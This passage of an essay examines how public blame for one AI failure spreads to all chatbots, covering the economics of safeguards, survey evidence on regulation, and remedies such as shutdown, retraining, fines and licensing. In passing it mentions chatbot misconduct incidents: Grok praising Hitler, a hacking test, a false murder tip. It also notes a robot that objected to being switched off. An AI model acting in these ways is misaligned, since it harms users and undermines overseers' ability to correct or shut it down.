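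These studies compared a failing algorithm with a failing person but had no version without a failure, so they can't show how much the failure itself lowered confidence in other algorithms. The harmless download in the office experiments provides that comparison, but only for moral judgments, not for expected mistakes.

The failures also affected what people were willing to do. In one study, parents read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan. They were then asked about applying for those benefits in their own state if it used the same method. Parents who read about the algorithm were less inclined to apply (d = 0.55). In another study, participants read about a failed attempt to monitor child abuse in one county, then rated their trust in a different police department. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 if both used an algorithm and 4.02 if both used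 a person. This is the article's largest effect on trust, but some of it may come from unease that people would feel about leaving child protection to software even without an earlier failure.

Longoni and colleagues say such reactions overgeneralise, because government agencies get their algorithms from many sources. That criticism is less convincing for chatbots. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, and researchers who replayed the UK hacking test found similar behaviour in several companies' models. A fault in one chatbot is therefore some reason to check the others.

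### What a careless company costs a careful one

If people treat chatbots as interchangeable, a careful developer can lose business because of a careless one, and the careless one doesn't bear all the losses it causes.

Suppose five companies sell chatbots. A scandal at any of them costs the industry $100 million in lost business: $40 million for the company responsible and $15 million for each of the others. Each company could prevent its own scandal with a $60 million safeguard, but none has a commercial reason to buy it, because it would spend $60 million to save itself $40 million. Yet if all five have a scandal, each loses $100 million, $40 million from its own and $60 million from the other four, whereas each would spend only $60 million if they all bought the safeguard.

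All the companies would therefore gain from a shared standard requiring the safeguard. But a company that quietly skipped it while the others paid would gain even more, since it would lose only the $40 million from its own scandal. A voluntary promise probably wouldn't hold for long. The companies would need an outside inspector, a penalty for cheating or a law, and a careful developer has a selfish reason to ask for such enforcement.

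A company can also try to persuade customers that its chatbot differs from a rival's. The note about different contractors worked well in the study of government algorithms, but it came from researchers with nothing to sell. People may give less weight to a company that announces its own chatbot would never do the same, a day after a rival's scandal. The company also draws attention to the scandal and invites journalists to look for a similar fault in its own product.

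When an AI system fails, a news story that blames "an AI" may damage the rest of the industry more than one that blames the company. Longoni and colleagues compared three versions of a story about wrong unemployment payments, blaming an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of the same mistake by another algorithm at 5.14, by another person at 4.46 and by another brand at 4.21. Headlines that blamed xAI for Grok's images may therefore have helped xAI's competitors.

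Whether naming the culprit makes companies more careful depends on whether the culprit then loses more customers. If it loses as many as all five companies would have lost together, it bears the full $100 million loss and has a good reason to buy the safeguard. If the other four companies keep the customers they would have lost, but the culprit loses no more than before, its loss is still only $40 million and it has no more reason to be careful. The brand study measured expected errors, not lost customers, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

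The finding about human oversight gives companies an incentive to advertise oversight that does little. A business could reassure customers by saying that a person checks every decision, even if that person has thirty seconds per case and no real power to object. When something went wrong, the reviewer would take the blame for a system they barely controlled, as Elish described.

Customers may distinguish between chatbots better than participants in these experiments did. Some GPT-4o users, for example, loved that model and hated its successor from the same company. But most people have never used the products behind some of the worst publicity. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 8% used Grok and 3% used Character.AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People who know a chatbot only from the news have no good experiences with it to weigh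 against a scandal, and about half of adults use no chatbot at all, so they have none with any chatbot.

Neither set of experiments tested whether good conduct by one chatbot, such as a kind reply, raises people's opinion of all chatbots. If it did, each company would have to share the credit for its good work with its competitors.

### Who wanted to slow AI down in 2023

The spillover experiments did not measure views on regulation. Surveys can show who supports regulation, but not what changed their minds. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 1,099 American adults in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The interviews took place between May and July 2023, months after ChatGPT's release and before most of the incidents that have since shaped its reputation, so the results reflect early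 opinion.

Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Support averaged 4.79 across three statements about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and 4.71 across three about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI.

Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. After adjusting for trust and background, respondents whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely the answers spread) scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. But the risk questions asked whether AI was likely to cause human extinction or harm future generations, and anyone who believes that is already very likely to support a ban.

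People who trusted AI technologies were less supportive of slowing AI (−0.18) and of banning it (−0.16). Trust in AI companies was also associated with less support for slowing AI (−0.14), but it had no significant association with support for bans.

Trust in government has a less clear link to support for regulation. In the full analysis, it went with more support for slowing AI (0.16) and for bans (0.12), which Bullock and colleagues interpret as a belief that government oversight can work. Yet in a simple comparison, people who said they trusted governments with AI were less likely to want it slowed (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust companies and the technology, and people who trust those see less need for rules. The positive link appears only when comparing people with the same level of trust in companies and AI. It also shrinks to 0.08 for both kinds of policy when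 the measure leaves out two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate, which aren't really about trust.

Bullock and colleagues say they could not test cause and effect. Fear of AI may lead people to support regulation, but people who dislike the technology for other reasons may also be more likely to call it dangerous. The survey did not ask whether respondents had heard about a particular chatbot's misconduct or whom they blamed for it.

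### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans surveyed thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 42% expected a negative one. The sample was 1,330 adults, interviewed between 17 February and 20 March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

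In a second survey round, with 1,320 people between 16 June and 19 July, 68% answered "too little". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) treats this as no change. During the same four months, opposition to a data centre near the respondent's home rose 12 points to 61%. People's views on AI can evidently shift quickly, but this shift concerned local construction, not how chatbots behave.

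Pew surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Many people must therefore want more regulation but doubt that the government will do it well.

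A 2024 survey included the same two questions, which allows a rough check on the effect of incidents. Between the surveys, Grok praised Hitler, OpenAI withdrew and restored GPT-4o, and the Raines sued over their son's death, yet the share with little confidence in companies was 59% both times. It fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The share doubting the government moved in the same directions but by more, from 70% to 61% among Republicans and from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, which explains this pattern much better than the chatbots' behavior does.

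People also seem to support regulation even when they hear an argument against it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 about five proposals before Congress. Majorities in both parties favoured all five, although respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. This is better evidence than a question about whether the government has done enough, which people can answer without considering any drawbacks of regulation.

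### Whether incidents cause the demand

No published experiment appears to have shown people a chatbot's misconduct and then measured their support for regulation. The office experiments measured moral judgments after an incident, and the AIMS survey measured trust and support for regulation without one. Together, they don't establish that a scandal builds support for new laws by lowering people's opinion of all AIs and therefore their trust. The evidence that a scandal lowers opinion of all AIs comes from a story about malware in an office, and the evidence that reduced trust creates support for new laws is a correlation from 2023. Nobody has tested, with the same participants, whether a lower opinion of AIs reduces trust.

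The closest study that Bullock and colleagues cite is by Heinrich and Witko, who found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. But losing a job to a machine is a different grievance from being insulted or deceived by one. In the experiment on human-like wording, several pages about catastrophic risk made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but those pages described possible future disasters, not a real company's failure.

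If a scandal happened to break during a survey, researchers could compare people interviewed just before the news with people interviewed just after. The two groups should otherwise be similar. This would work best for a sudden scandal, such as Grok's posts about Hitler, and less well for a lawsuit that stayed in the news for months.

The people polled may want regulation for many other reasons, such as job losses, electricity bills or privacy. In Pew's survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to make their personal information less secure. A politician who cites the 68% as a response to chatbot scandals is assuming a motive that the pollsters didn't ask about.

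### Punishing the machine or the company

People who are angry with an AI may want something different from people who are angry with its maker. In the 2023 survey, after controlling for perceived risk, distrust of the technology predicted support for bans but distrust of companies did not. This is only weak evidence for the difference, because no question covered fines or a particular offender.

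Researchers have made little progress on what punishing an AI would involve. Ungless and colleagues describe a study of self-driving cars that measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". Some legal scholars have proposed deletion as an AI's equivalent of the death penalty, and work for the public good as its equivalent of community service. Others think these ideas are poorly worked out. It isn't clear that people would see deletion as a punishment. In one experiment, participants hesitated to switch off a robot only when it objected and said it was afraid of the dark.

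Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", where the law punishes someone but the victim still feels that nobody has answered for the harm. They quote Mulligan's argument that victims can't simply choose to be satisfied by a developer's punishment when a robot seems to have hurt them. An older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra shows how strong the impulse to punish a machine can be. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that a computer that had cheated them would get less, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

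The conduct of real victims casts some doubt on the gap. The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, and the Philadelphia police demanded better safeguards from Anthropic. A court would not have let the Raines sue ChatGPT, so their choice of defendant shows little about what would satisfy them. The police could have criticised the model, but they criticised the company instead. But they were an institution making a public complaint, and a person hurt by a chatbot might feel differently.

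Each remedy also does a different job, whatever satisfaction it brings:

- **Shutdown** stops one system quickly. It teaches the company little if a replacement is ready, and it takes a useful product away from people who had done nothing wrong. Microsoft shut Tay down within hours in 2016 and still released Sydney seven years later.
- **Retraining** deals with the behaviour itself. In studies that Ungless and colleagues describe, participants thought that punishing an AI could serve to reform it. The company usually does the retraining, so outsiders need some way to check the result.
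- **Fines** make carelessness more expensive for the company responsible. In the example of the five chatbot companies, any fine above $20 million would make the safeguard worth buying.
- **Licensing** requires every company to meet a standard before release. This would solve the problem of one company skipping the safeguard, but careful developers would have to go through the same process as careless ones, and small companies could find it hard to afford.

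If people conclude from one company's scandal that all AIs behave badly, fining that company will seem inadequate, and they may prefer licensing or a ban for the whole industry. A careful developer would then face compliance costs as well as lost customers because of its rival's mistake. The office experiments also suggest that an AI's bad act slightly lowers people's concern for AIs in general, which might make them more willing to accept a shutdown. Both effects are guesses until researchers ask people directly which remedies they support.

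### Blame as a clue to what went wrong

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) accept that an AI can't be responsible but object to dismissing public blame of it as scapegoating. They argue that institutions should treat blame as evidence of what has failed. Their article is an opinion piece that draws on earlier research and has no new data. The table shows the article's three kinds of blame.

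| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What may have failed | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system is too hard to understand | Explain how it reaches its results |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over decisions that belong to people | Restore meaningful human oversight |
| Condemnation | "the system put lives at risk" | The system has crossed a moral line | Change the rules for its use as well as the technology |

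The scheme fits some of the cases well. GPT-4o users complained of diminished control when ChatGPT sent their messages to another model, and a better explanation of the routing would not have satisfied those who wanted to choose the model themselves. Police responded to the false murder tip with condemnation. Under this scheme, an apology from the model would not address either complaint.

The scheme works less well for the case that opens the article. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm they say was used to deny care that doctors had approved. They allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Under the scheme, a relative's complaint that nobody could explain the algorithm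 would count as an expression of ignorance, and the recommended remedy would be more transparency. But if the allegation is true, the main failure was the company's decision to keep using a tool it knew was bad, and explaining the tool more clearly would not correct that.

People can only complain about what they can see. A patient sees the refusal letter, and may learn that an algorithm was involved, but doesn't see the meeting at which managers discussed the error rate. Killoran and Park recognise that people tend to blame the target they can see, and they want investigators to work back from it to the people who designed and deployed the system. Used that way, a complaint is a good reason to open an investigation, but it doesn't reliably predict what the investigation will find.

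A regulator who counted complaints would also have to allow for spillover. Some of the anger at one company's chatbot may come from what another company's chatbot did, so complaints could rise about a company that had changed nothing.
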